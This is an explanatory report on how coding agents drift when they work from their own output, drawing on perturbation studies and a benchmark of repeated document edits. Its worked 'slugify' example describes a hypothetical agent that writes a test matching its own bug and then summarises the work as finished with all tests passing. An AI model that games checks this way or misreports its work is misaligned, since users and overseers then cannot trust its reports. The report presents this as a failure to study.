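# How stable coding agents are when they work from their own output, compared with inputs perturbed from outside

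## How a coding agent comes to read its own output

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, run and repair software over many steps, with little or no human help. The model only turns input text into output text. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the commands in that output and adds the results to the model's next input. After a few dozen rounds, the model is working partly from its own earlier work, including any mistakes in it.

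Researchers usually test the robustness of coding models by changing the input from outside, for example by rewording a request or putting it into capital letters, and counting how many more programs fail. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) argued in *EVALOOOP* that such tests cannot capture the stability an autonomous agent needs, because the agent's later inputs come from the model itself. Several groups have run experiments that bear on this claim. Interpreting their results requires keeping track of where each piece of text came from.

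### One small task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, a request to run a command or edit a file. If the model makes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the old one, word for word, so the input keeps growing. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

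Suppose a user wants a function `slugify`, which turns an article's title into the last part of its web address. The result should be in lower case, with hyphens for spaces and never two hyphens in a row. The user has already written three tests. At the first step, the model reads none of its own output. Engineers wrote the general instructions and the tool descriptions, the harness filled in the working directory, and the user wrote the request. The model then outputs a command to open the file `text.py` and the tests. At the second step, it reads its own short command and the two files, which people wrote.

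Now the model writes the function. Its code replaces each space with a hyphen, so a title with two spaces between words comes out with two hyphens. At the third step, this faulty code is part of the input, along with the request it violates. The model runs the three tests, and all pass because none contains a double space. The Python interpreter produced that result by running the model's code against tests written by a human.

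At the fourth step, the model adds its own test and takes the expected value from the function's current behavior, which turns two spaces into two hyphens. Four tests now pass. The model then opens `text.py` again to write a second function that calls the first. It uses the same command as at the start, but the model has now written part of the text that the command returns. If the second function treats double hyphens as correct, the original mistake has spread to new code, and anyone who fixes it will make the fourth test fail.

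Much later, when the prompt approaches the length limit, the harness has the model write a summary. A summary such as "`slugify` finished, all tests pass" would fairly describe the record but omit the one requirement in the request that the code doesn't meet.

*CLEANER* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, writes the history before step t as a list that starts with the user's request x and continues with triples (r, c, o) of the model's reasoning, its code, and the observation that comes back. The observation is o = E(c), where E is the environment that executes the code. Only x is independent of the model, since the model writes the reasoning and the code, and the observation depends on the code it chose to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise counts both the model's tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the environment's tokens as part of an agent's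 trajectory, because both influence what the model does next.

### The three channels

Earlier output can return to the model through three channels. The transcript is the record of earlier messages, actions and results that the agent reads before its next step. The workspace is the files and other persistent state outside the transcript that the agent's actions change. Summaries and memory notes are text that the model writes to replace or supplement the transcript. An error can be in one channel and absent from another. In the example above, wiping the transcript would leave the faulty function on disk. Restoring the file to its old state would leave confident remarks about a finished function in the transcript.

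In preliminary measurements on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports, *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that observations, the text returned by tools, made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of the coding agent SWE-agent. This count sorts tokens by how they entered the transcript, not by who first wrote them, so a file that the model created ten steps earlier counts as an observation when the model reopens it. Whether an agent soon reads mostly its own work therefore depends a good deal on the task. It may well do so when it builds a program from scratch, but when it fixes a single line in a large old repository, it mostly reads other people's work.

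The third channel also changes the mix of model-written text and tool output in the transcript. *Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic (He, 2026), describes several ways to keep a long run within the model's length limit. One of them, tool-result clearing, replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and the record of each call. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens and leaves the three most recent tool uses intact. Because clearing removes only tool output, it raises the share of the transcript that the model wrote. To see a cleared result again, the agent has to repeat the call.

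Compaction goes further by replacing the whole conversation, including user messages, tool results and any earlier summaries, with a summary from which the agent continues. He calls it "lossy by design" and warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. Bolin recounts that in an early version of Codex, the model's summary became the new input. The current version also passes along an encrypted item that represents the model's understanding of the conversation, but users cannot read it to check what was kept.

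Memory notes are files that the agent writes for itself and consults in later sessions. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe long coding projects in which a plan file and status logs carry milestones and validation commands across sessions. These files are stored in the workspace but serve the same purpose as a summary. The researchers also warn that stored experience can propagate errors without quality control.

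### Four terms

Self-generated input is text, code or state that a model wrote at an earlier step and reads at a later one. It can arrive through any of the three channels, for example when a tool reads back a file the model wrote.

An external perturbation is a change that a tester makes to the model's input, such as rewording it, reformatting it or injecting text. Fang and colleagues give as examples putting the whole input in capital letters, explicitly labelling the parts of the prompt, and adding explanatory sentences. A false answer that a tester writes into the transcript and presents as the model's own is harder to classify, because it imitates self-generated input. It is still an external perturbation because the tester wrote it, and the distinction matters because the planted mistake may not be one the model would have made.

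Intrinsic stability is how well a model keeps its work correct over many steps when it generates its own later inputs and nobody disturbs them. The phrase comes from Fang and colleagues, who contrast it with robustness to outside attack. Its opposite is drift, a gradual departure from the original task or from correct work.

An anchor is information in the loop that the model did not write, such as test results, compiler messages or the original specification. Fu and colleagues call compilers, type checkers and unit tests "deterministic sensors", whose signals the harness can use to decide whether to continue, revise or stop. How reliable an anchor is depends on where its standard came from. In the `slugify` example, the interpreter correctly reported four passes, but the model had supplied the fourth expected value, so that pass shows only that the code matches the model's own expectation.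 Some systems described in the survey have models supply the tests by design. In AgentCoder, for instance, one agent writes the program and another designs the tests. Running the code is still an outside check on crashes and mismatches, but it is a weaker check on whether the program does what the user asked.

### Who chooses the inputs

A tester who perturbs prompts chooses a set of altered inputs and gives it to every model in the comparison. The inputs that an agent meets at step 40 depend on what the model did at steps 1 to 39, so another model would have met different ones. A failure rate measured on the tester's inputs therefore applies to the agent's run only to the extent that the two sets of inputs are similar. If they are very similar, outside tests would miss little. If they are not, the tests could miss failures that occur in the agent's run, and experiments are needed to find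 out whether this happens.

Researchers in robotics and game playing worked on this problem well before there were coding agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that standard theory assumes training and test data come from the same source, but in imitation learning the program's own behaviour influences the situations it is tested on. A driving program trained only on an expert who stays in the middle of the road has no examples of how to return from the edge, so its first small error makes further errors more likely.

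Their result is restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Then over T steps the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the excess would be about Tε.

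*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the extra factor of T comes from. The chance that the first error falls at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a learner that never recovers loses that step and every step after it. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps over a 100-step run and about 18.8 over a 200-step run, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each error affected only its own step, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

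The bound is an upper limit, but on some problems the excess cost does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how easily an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If ε is measured in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to later cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the excess cost is at most uTε. If an expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the excess grows at most in proportion to T. But u can grow with T when a mistake ruins everything that follows, and the bound then grows with the square of T again. Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. In the worst case, however, even methods that can query an expert do no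 better than plain copying, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*.

The first ε is an error rate on situations that someone other than the learner produced, which matters when comparing outside tests with agent runs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes learners that do well on held-out data but perform worse, often dramatically, once they act on their own.

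Language generation has a similar problem. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) observed that a text model learns to predict each word from the correct preceding words, but at test time it must predict from its own earlier output. They called this discrepancy exposure bias because the model is never exposed to its own output during training, and its errors can accumulate as it generates text. Their solution resembled DAgger in that they let the model continue from its own words during training, and they rewarded the quality of the whole sequence.

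It is uncertain how much of this applies to present coding models. The networks of 2015 learned only by imitation. Developers now give most models in agent systems further training, some of it reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, which may teach them to recover from their own mistakes. A coding agent can also correct course when a test fails, while the sentence generators had no such feedback. The older theory still explains how a model's own output could be especially harmful as input, and it holds that the amount of harm depends on how well the model recovers.

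### Constant error, and error with repair

Long runs fail more often than short ones even if self-generated input does no special harm. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show this with a simple calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They assume that every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects an error. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ, and the number of steps that a model completes without an error with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p).

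With p = 0.99, the chance of a flawless run after 100 steps is about 37%, and the model completes a run of about 69 steps half the time. With p = 0.999, the figures are about 90% and 693 steps. In both cases the model is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1, so success should fall over a long run even if the model's own output does no harm. Only a steeper fall than pᵗ, or some other comparison, would show that the output is making things worse. Both assumptions are simplifications, and Sinha and colleagues themselves report that the error rate rises once a transcript contains earlier errors.

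Dropping the second assumption changes the result more than one might expect. This two-state model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. At any moment the work is either correct or wrong. Correct work becomes wrong with probability a per step, and wrong work becomes correct again with probability r per step. In the long run these changes balance, and the work is wrong a/(a+r) of the time. The table shows the probability that the work is wrong after a given number of steps, starting from correct work with a = 0.01.

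| Repair probability r | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |

The last row is the constant-error baseline again, with p = 0.99. The first two rows describe models that make errors equally often, but one takes two steps on average to correct an error and the other takes twenty. The slower one spends about eight times as much of its working time in error. In a real project, r would probably not stay fixed either, because a mistake that five later functions rely on should be harder to remove than a new one.

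The three rows are identical after one step, and the usual perturbation test covers only one step. The tester gives the model an altered task, the model answers once, and the score is the share of wrong answers. That share doesn't measure a, because a concerns correct states that the agent reached by its own work, not prompts that somebody else rewrote. It doesn't measure r either, because the model never sees its own broken work. To estimate a, an experimenter has to let the model continue from its own correct output and see when it fails, then keep the run going after the failure to estimate r.

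## Tests that perturb the input from outside

A perturbation test rewrites the prompt or the surrounding code without changing the right answer, then compares the model's scores before and after. For code, the usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes all tests. If the rewrite doesn't change the task, a drop larger than chance would explain suggests a weakness in the model.

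Comparing an agent's scores on original and rewritten code can mislead if the rewrite changes the task or if the scores differ by chance. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to address both problems. They wrote 14 code transformations, such as swapping the branches of a conditional, renaming local variables and inserting code that never runs, and applied each one wherever it fitted in three large Python projects. All of the roughly 43,000 tests in those projects gave the same result as before. To account for chance, they ran each agent 20 times on every original task and once on each of 20 altered versions. The repeated runs on the original task, or undisturbed control runs, show how much an agent's results vary without any perturbation.

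### Thirteen models and three rewrites

Fang and colleagues used a simpler design to make the case for EvaLooop, their own test, in which a model turns code into a description and back. They took 13 models and MBPP Plus, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and rewrote every prompt in three ways. A typical prompt consists of a sentence and one test, and the test is the same in all versions:

`assert set(similar_elements((3, 4, 5, 6),(5, 7, 4, 10))) == set((4, 5))`

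Only the text around it changes.

| Version | Text around the test |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists. |
| Capital letters | WRITE A FUNCTION TO FIND THE SHARED ELEMENTS FROM THE GIVEN TWO LISTS. |
| Labelled structure | The original sentence, with "Task:" in front of it and "Test Case:" in front of the test |
| Added verbiage | The original sentence after a polite request to implement a detailed specification, then a reminder to satisfy the test, and at the end a request to handle all edge cases and follow good Python practice |

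These are the pass@1 scores for seven of the models.

| Model | Original | Capitals | Labels | Verbiage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 | 0.646 | 0.291 | 0.011 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.545 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.586 | 0.468 | 0.458 | 0.360 |
| Codestral-22B-v0.1 | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
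| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.788 |
| o3-mini | 0.815 | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.818 |

Nine of the 13 models stayed within 2.4 percentage points of their original score under all three rewrites. All the large drops came from the first three models in the table. Codestral scored higher than its original score under every rewrite.

Fang and colleagues draw three claims from this, and each could be true without the others. The first is that rewrites mostly no longer hurt models that have had post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning done after initial training. The second is that different rewrites favour different models, so a developer who relies on one rewrite may pick the wrong model. The third is that perturbing the input from outside cannot measure how stable a model is when it works from its own output.

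### Whether outside changes still hurt strong models

All 13 models had post-training, including the three that broke, so it can't be what protects the others, even though most of the models' scores fit the claim about it. A high starting score doesn't guarantee stability either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B began half a point below GPT-4.1 and lost almost 22 points when a few sentences of padding were added.

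The rewrites were also very mild, and none of them touched the code, files or tools that an agent works with. *AgentPerturb* (2026) sorts perturbations of agents into 12 families and illustrates each with an example from the same repository-coding task. One example carries over discussion from an unrelated repository, and another adds duplicate names for the same operation. These three format changes cover a small part of that range.

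Harsher changes sharply lowered newer models' scores. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people have checked, and rearranged the repositories so that the programs behaved as before but were harder to navigate. It routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, renamed the file that needed fixing and placed near-copies with altered details beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. Across eight models, the average share of bugs fixed fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. GPT-4.1, which had lost at most 2.4 points to the rewrites on MBPP Plus, fell from 38.4% to 18.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest proportional drop, from 75.2% to 63.2%.

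Some of that fall probably comes from extra work rather than confusion over how the code looks. The agents opened an average of 13.2 files per task, up from 4.8, and a person would also need longer in such a repository. The milder transformations of Mahmud and colleagues lowered scores by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what the tester changes, and the claim that outside tests no longer reveal much instability is true at most for light reformatting.

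### Whether the rankings mean anything

The claim about rankings has better support. deepseek-coder-7b scored 9 points above Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with added verbiage, but 74 points below it with labels. Mahmud and colleagues found a similar reversal without changing the kind of perturbation. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models on SWE-bench Verified in one harness, mini-SWE agent, and the most brittle in another, OpenCode.

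Tests can disagree because a model has one weakness and not another, though Fang and colleagues call the disagreement bias. It is a problem only for someone who wants a single number for robustness. A developer whose harness labels every prompt would want to know about the collapse of deepseek-coder-7b, however well it copes with padding. Among the nine models whose scores hardly changed, differences of a point or so are too small to rank them.

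The score of 0.011 is somewhat suspicious, because adding the words "Task" and "Test Case" seems unlikely to take a model from solving almost two thirds of the exercises to solving nearly none. The labels may have confused the model or led it to answer in a form that the marking script couldn't parse. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that rigid rules for extracting answers mark correct ones as wrong, and that earlier work exaggerated models' sensitivity to prompts for this reason. Fang and colleagues did not analyse the failed outputs, so this explanation is untested.

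Codestral's score rose from 0.607 to 0.706 with labels, which suggests that the original format suited it badly. The original prompt is only one of many possible formats, and a model's measured loss depends partly on which one the tester starts from. The verbiage also asks the model to handle all edge cases, which the original prompt does not, so it is not entirely redundant. A model that responds by adding input checks could fail a test that its plainer program would have passed. This may have happened to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but that is a guess.

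### What the rewrites leave open

The claim about self-generated input does not follow from these scores, though it may well be right. The testers wrote every prompt, and no model read its own output. A model with the same score in all four columns might be stable or unstable when working from its own output. Supporting the claim would require running the same models on rewritten prompts and in a loop on their own output, and finding that their losses in the first test poorly predict their losses in the second.

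Without such a comparison, the distinction between inputs perturbed from outside and a model's own output rests on the conceptual point that testers and models produce different inputs. That point doesn't settle whether the models that do badly on one kind are mostly the same ones that do badly on the other.

### Renaming and reordering code under a working agent

Tests on whole agents are more relevant here, because an agent reads its own output whether or not its input is perturbed. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) ran two commercial agents on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex used GPT-5.1-codex.

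Each task came in four versions, the first of which was the original. For the second, Drăgoi renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, using plausible names from a language model, and updated the tests and task description to match. The third version added changes to control flow, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops. The fourth also shuffled the order of methods within each class. Each agent attempted every version ten times, except that Codex skipped one task. Of the 1,960 runs, 1,878 produced usable results. The score for a run was the share of the project's tests that passed, or zero if the code did not compile.

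Neither agent got significantly worse. Claude Code's average score rose by 2.6, 1.6 and 2.1 points on the three altered versions, and Codex's changed by −0.3, +1.3 and +0.1. These differences are all smaller than the standard deviation of scores when an agent repeated the same task under the same conditions, which was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Drăgoi also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a change of more than 2.5 points in either direction. The test ruled out such a change for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and was inconclusive for the rest. But averaging over ten runs and two dozen tasks removes much of the noise, so a drop as large as the one in *RepoMirage* would have been hard to miss.

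Drăgoi contrasts this with earlier work on models that had no tools. De Koning and colleagues found that similar changes cut the success of program repair by 4.1% to 16.0%, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found falls of up to 70% when models predicted a program's output. Drăgoi attributes the difference to agents' ability to search the repository, run tests and correct themselves. In this report's terms, the loop supplies anchors. Both agents tended to search and read more in the fully altered version, although most of these increases were not significant. The explanation is plausible, but the agents also ran on newer models than the earlier studies used, and he did not test the same models without tools. He also renamed code only in the files that the correct solution touches and their near neighbours, so an agent could still have recognised other parts of the project from training.

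Even a perfectly precise study of this kind would provide little evidence about intrinsic stability, because it measures the difference between two scores from the same agent, and the agent works from its own output in both conditions. Suppose that in a fifth of its runs an agent builds on its own early mistake and never recovers, and that renaming variables doesn't change this. The measured effect of renaming would be zero. In Drăgoi's data, 4.1% of Claude Code's runs and 6.9% of Codex's ended in code that did not compile even on the original, unperturbed tasks. Some of those failures may have built up over many steps, and others may have been slips at the end. The control runs contain the evidence, but the comparison uses them only as a baseline.

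### Changing the wording and changing the task's surroundings

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, compares changes to the instruction with changes to the agent's environment. The researchers tested Codex running GPT-5-mini and the open-source agent OpenHands running Kimi-K2. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, one for data transformation and one for function calling.

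Raj and colleagues measure consistency as the share of pairs of attempts at the same task, across its versions, in which both attempts pass or both fail. With paraphrases, back-translations (into another language and back again) and inserted noise, the score mostly lay between 0.75 and 0.90, which they regard as relatively high. But an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, and occasional chance failures lower the score. An agent that solved a task 90% of the time regardless of wording would get the same result in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of pairs. Scores in this range are therefore compatible with wording having no effect.

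Some changes to the environment did far more damage. When the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, the accuracy of OpenHands with Kimi-K2 fell to 0.253, with a large standard error of 0.165. When the function-calling tasks required an answer in XML instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.001. But on a subset of 50 bug reports, adding unused functions to the source files did no progressive harm as their number rose from 10 to 75 per file, which agrees with the Delft results. Agents seem to cope with code that looks different and to have more trouble when they must get information or give an answer in an unfamiliar way.

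Raj and colleagues attribute the XML collapse to malformed output, but the run they print as an example failed differently. The agent called a file-editing tool without a required parameter, and received an error message that named the missing parameter. It still repeated the mistake, making it about 18 times in all before the run timed out after 300 seconds. The tester's change started this failure, but by the end the agent was reading a transcript full of its own failed calls. An outside perturbation can evidently start a failure that continues as the agent works from its own output. One run is not enough to tell whether the earlier failures made the later ones more likely.

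The examples also show how easily a rewrite changes the task. One original prompt is a request for the colour values of navy, purple and maroon. The back-translated version replaces maroon with burgundy, which has different values. The agent passed the original and failed the back-translated version, and the study counts this as inconsistency.

### Sets of related problems

Some researchers avoid the problem of keeping questions equivalent by using variants that have different correct answers. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built a benchmark called Turbulence, described in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, from 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or strings. One template asks for a function that adds up the even integers in a list between two positions, both inclusive. Filling in 1 and 8 gives one question, and filling in 100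 and 200 gives another. The correct program differs each time, so the tests and the reference solution have the same blanks as the question and are filled in with the same values. Each template yields 100 questions, called a neighbourhood.

They put all 6,000 questions to 22 models, five times at each of two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). For each neighbourhood they report the share of all answers that are correct, the share of questions the model gets right at least once, and the share it gets right every time. The last two scores help distinguish models with the same average. If one model always solves the same half of the questions and another has an even chance on each attempt, both are right half the time, but the first solves 50% of questions on all five attempts and the second only about 3%.

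All 22 models solved some neighbourhoods completely, others not at all, and a significant portion only in part, even though the questions within a neighbourhood differ only in the values filled in. A model that had learned the general method would probably not add up the numbers between positions 1 and 8 correctly and then fail between 100 and 200.

This design resembles one failure that can happen in a loop more closely than paraphrasing does. When a model restates its own task, it may alter a number or drop a condition, and its next program then solves a slightly different problem. If a summary of the example above lost the words "both inclusive", the model might write an otherwise correct function that leaves out the last position. Honarvar and colleagues would mark that program as correct if their template had asked for it, because their tests change with the question, but in a loop the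 user's request stays the same, so the program is wrong for the user.

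## DELEGATE-52: damage to files over long chains of edits

An agent on a real project usually edits the same files repeatedly, so a mistake in one edit can carry over to the next. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how repeated edits affect files, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 professional fields, including Python programs, accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. After 20 edits, files edited by the three best models had lost about a quarter of their score on average, but Python files were almost undamaged.

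### One round trip

Every run starts from a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens that the researchers found online. Writing out the correct result of each edit would take an expert in each field, so they chose reversible edits and paired each forward instruction with a backward instruction that undoes the change. A program can then check whether the model restored the original content, as a perfect model would.

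One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. The harness then gives the model those files in a new session, with an instruction to merge them into one file in chronological order. If the model leaves out a payment for train tickets during the split, it can't restore the payment during the merge, because the new session has no copy of the original ledger. The payment will still be missing when the model follows another pair of instructions to convert the amounts to euros and back.

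A full run consists of ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each document has between five and ten pairs of instructions, and the harness works through them in shuffled order, starting again when it runs out. Only the files pass from one session to the next. The model sees no record of earlier instructions or its own reasoning, so errors can carry over only through the files. However, when an edit would destroy information, such as the order of sections, the instruction tells the model to save that information in a separate file, which serves as a memory note that the model has to rely on in the next session.

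Little in the loop comes from outside the model that could correct its errors. No test or compiler checks whether its last edit was right. The outside input includes instructions written under human supervision and, in each session, 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are related documents that the edit doesn't need. For Hack Club, these include a chart of accounts and the expense reimbursement policy.

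### Scoring without a human reader

For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser that turns a document into structured data, and a function that compares the result with the original. A recipe becomes lists of ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms leaves the score unchanged. They calibrated these functions by deleting blocks from documents and requiring the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

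The score measures how much content survives, so it only partly reflects how well the model edits. If the model files a hotel bill under food, merging the files puts the bill back in its original place, and the mistake doesn't lower the score. A model could also score well by returning the file unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and it judged that the model had made a real attempt in 93.8% of them. But the model only partly carried out about one edit in six, and partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

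The scoring weights errors differently in each field, so a score of 75 does not mean that a quarter of the lines are wrong. In IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?*, Laban described the figures as a stress test that does not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction.

### Nineteen models after 20 edits

These are average scores out of 100 for seven of the 19 models.

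| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three models lost 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Progress has been fast, though, since the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, so the 25-point loss applies to models of that period.

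The 19 models rank in nearly the same order after two edits as after 20, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The DELEGATE-52 paper argues that short tests don't reliably predict long ones, citing GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, which were level after two edits and almost 16 points apart after 20, but those two are exceptions. Scores after two edits therefore predict which models will do well in a long run much better than they predict how much each model will lose. The two-edit test is also a short version of the same task, so this result is no evidence that a test with reworded prompts would predict long runs as well.

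### Why Python is different

Python was the only field in which most models, 17 of the 19, met the standard for readiness. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss of less than 1% on Python. Over the same 20 edits, strong models lost 19% to 34% across all fields.

This advantage varies across the kinds of files a programmer edits. After one round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 95.6 in the category containing code and configuration files, compared with 97.3 in science and engineering and 89.9 for everyday documents. Laban and colleagues found less damage in repetitive, densely structured files and more in ordinary prose, although the effects were small. They also mention that developers can train models on code by checking the results automatically. Models have presumably also been trained on far more Python than textile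 patterns.

The Python result is good evidence that rewriting its own code is not enough to make a model's work decay. But the files were short, and each pair of edits was meant to leave the program as it was. Most programming is meant to change the program, and the agent has to build on whatever structure it chose earlier. The scoring also compares parsed files, and a high similarity score is weaker evidence that the program still works than a passing test suite would be.

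A correct edit can also change more than it needs to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured this excess in models' fixes to programs, using a measure based on edit distance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, the excess fell from 0.145 with a generic prompt to 0.077 with an explicit one, while the share of correct fixes rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.7%. These were single edits, but over many edits, unneeded changes might pile up without lowering a score that ignores differences in form.

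### Longer files, distractors and tools

Follow-up experiments varied one condition at a time, and the table gives the scores for GPT 5.4. The two rows on file size come from tests in five fields, run without distractors, so they can be compared with each other but not with the other rows.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
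| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| File of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| File of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Each additional 1,000 tokens of file length lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. Long files clearly lose more over long chains. Laban and colleagues describe this as damage that snowballs, but a constant rate of damage would also produce that pattern. The loss per 1,000 tokens grew only fivefold while the number of round trips grew tenfold. If every round trip had removed the same share of a file's remaining score as the first, the gap between the shortest and longest files would have reached about 41 points, rather than the 31.5 observed.

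The distractor files are an external perturbation. They lowered GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten, so a test that stopped after one round trip would have underestimated their effect on a long job. Some of the growth comes from the distractors being present every time, and the early differences are noisy. GPT 4.1 scored slightly higher with distractors after one round trip and 2.8 points lower after ten.

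All four GPT models that were given tools did worse with them, by about 6 points on average. This is surprising, because an agent could leave the distractors unopened and use a script to change only the relevant lines. The harness let models read, write and delete files and run Python, but it had no command for replacing a single passage, so to correct one entry a model had to write a script or reproduce the whole file. GPT 5.4 used scripts alone for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for 10%. Microsoft cautions that the harness doesn't represent production systems, where verification loops and specialised tools can limit the damage, but doesn't measure how much they help. A fair test for coding agents would include a tool for targeted edits and a check of the file afterwards.

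The researchers also extended some runs to 100 edits, reusing the same instructions. GPT 5.4's score fell 27 points over the first 20 edits, to 72.9, but only 14 more over the next 80, to 58.7.

### A few large failures

Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lower the score by at least ten points, account for 81% to 97% of all the damage, depending on the model. After 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had suffered at least one, along with 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. The GPT 5.4 runs with any critical failures lost about 48 points to them on average, while files in its other runs stayed mostly intact. The failures come at different times in different runs, so the average score declines slowly and evenly.

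Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. One syntax error can make a large part of a file unreadable to a parser, and the researchers' corrections for common formatting errors can't cover every case. But some edits can also do a lot of real damage at once. For example, a model that forgets one category when merging the ledger loses every payment in it.

A few clean edits are therefore weak evidence that an agent's next edit will be clean. In the weakest models, 70% to 73% of the loss was missing content, which a supervisor may notice because the file gets shorter. In the two Claude models, missing content made up only 22% to 27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was present but wrong.

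### Whether errors breed more errors

Laban and colleagues write that errors compound over long interactions. This could mean that damage accumulates because each edit does its own harm, whatever state the file is in, or that a damaged file makes the next edit more likely to go wrong. Only the second would show that models work worse from their own mistakes.

As with error-free steps in a long run, the baseline is a constant rate, meaning each round trip does the same proportional damage as the first. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the score in the first round trip. Repeating that ten times would leave 0.943¹⁰, or 55.6%, but the measured score was 71.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 against a baseline of 72.2. All 19 models finished above their baselines, so the rate of damage fell, on average, after the first round trip.

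This doesn't rule out compounding, because the average decline can slow even if damage compounds within each file, when some files are damaged much faster than others. If half the files lost 10% in every round trip and the other half lost nothing, the average would be 95 after one round trip and 67 after ten, compared with 60 at a constant 5% loss. The critical failures fit this explanation. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure. Of the runs with none in the first nine round trips, only about 4% had one in the tenth, presumably because most of the files that were easy to damage had already failed.

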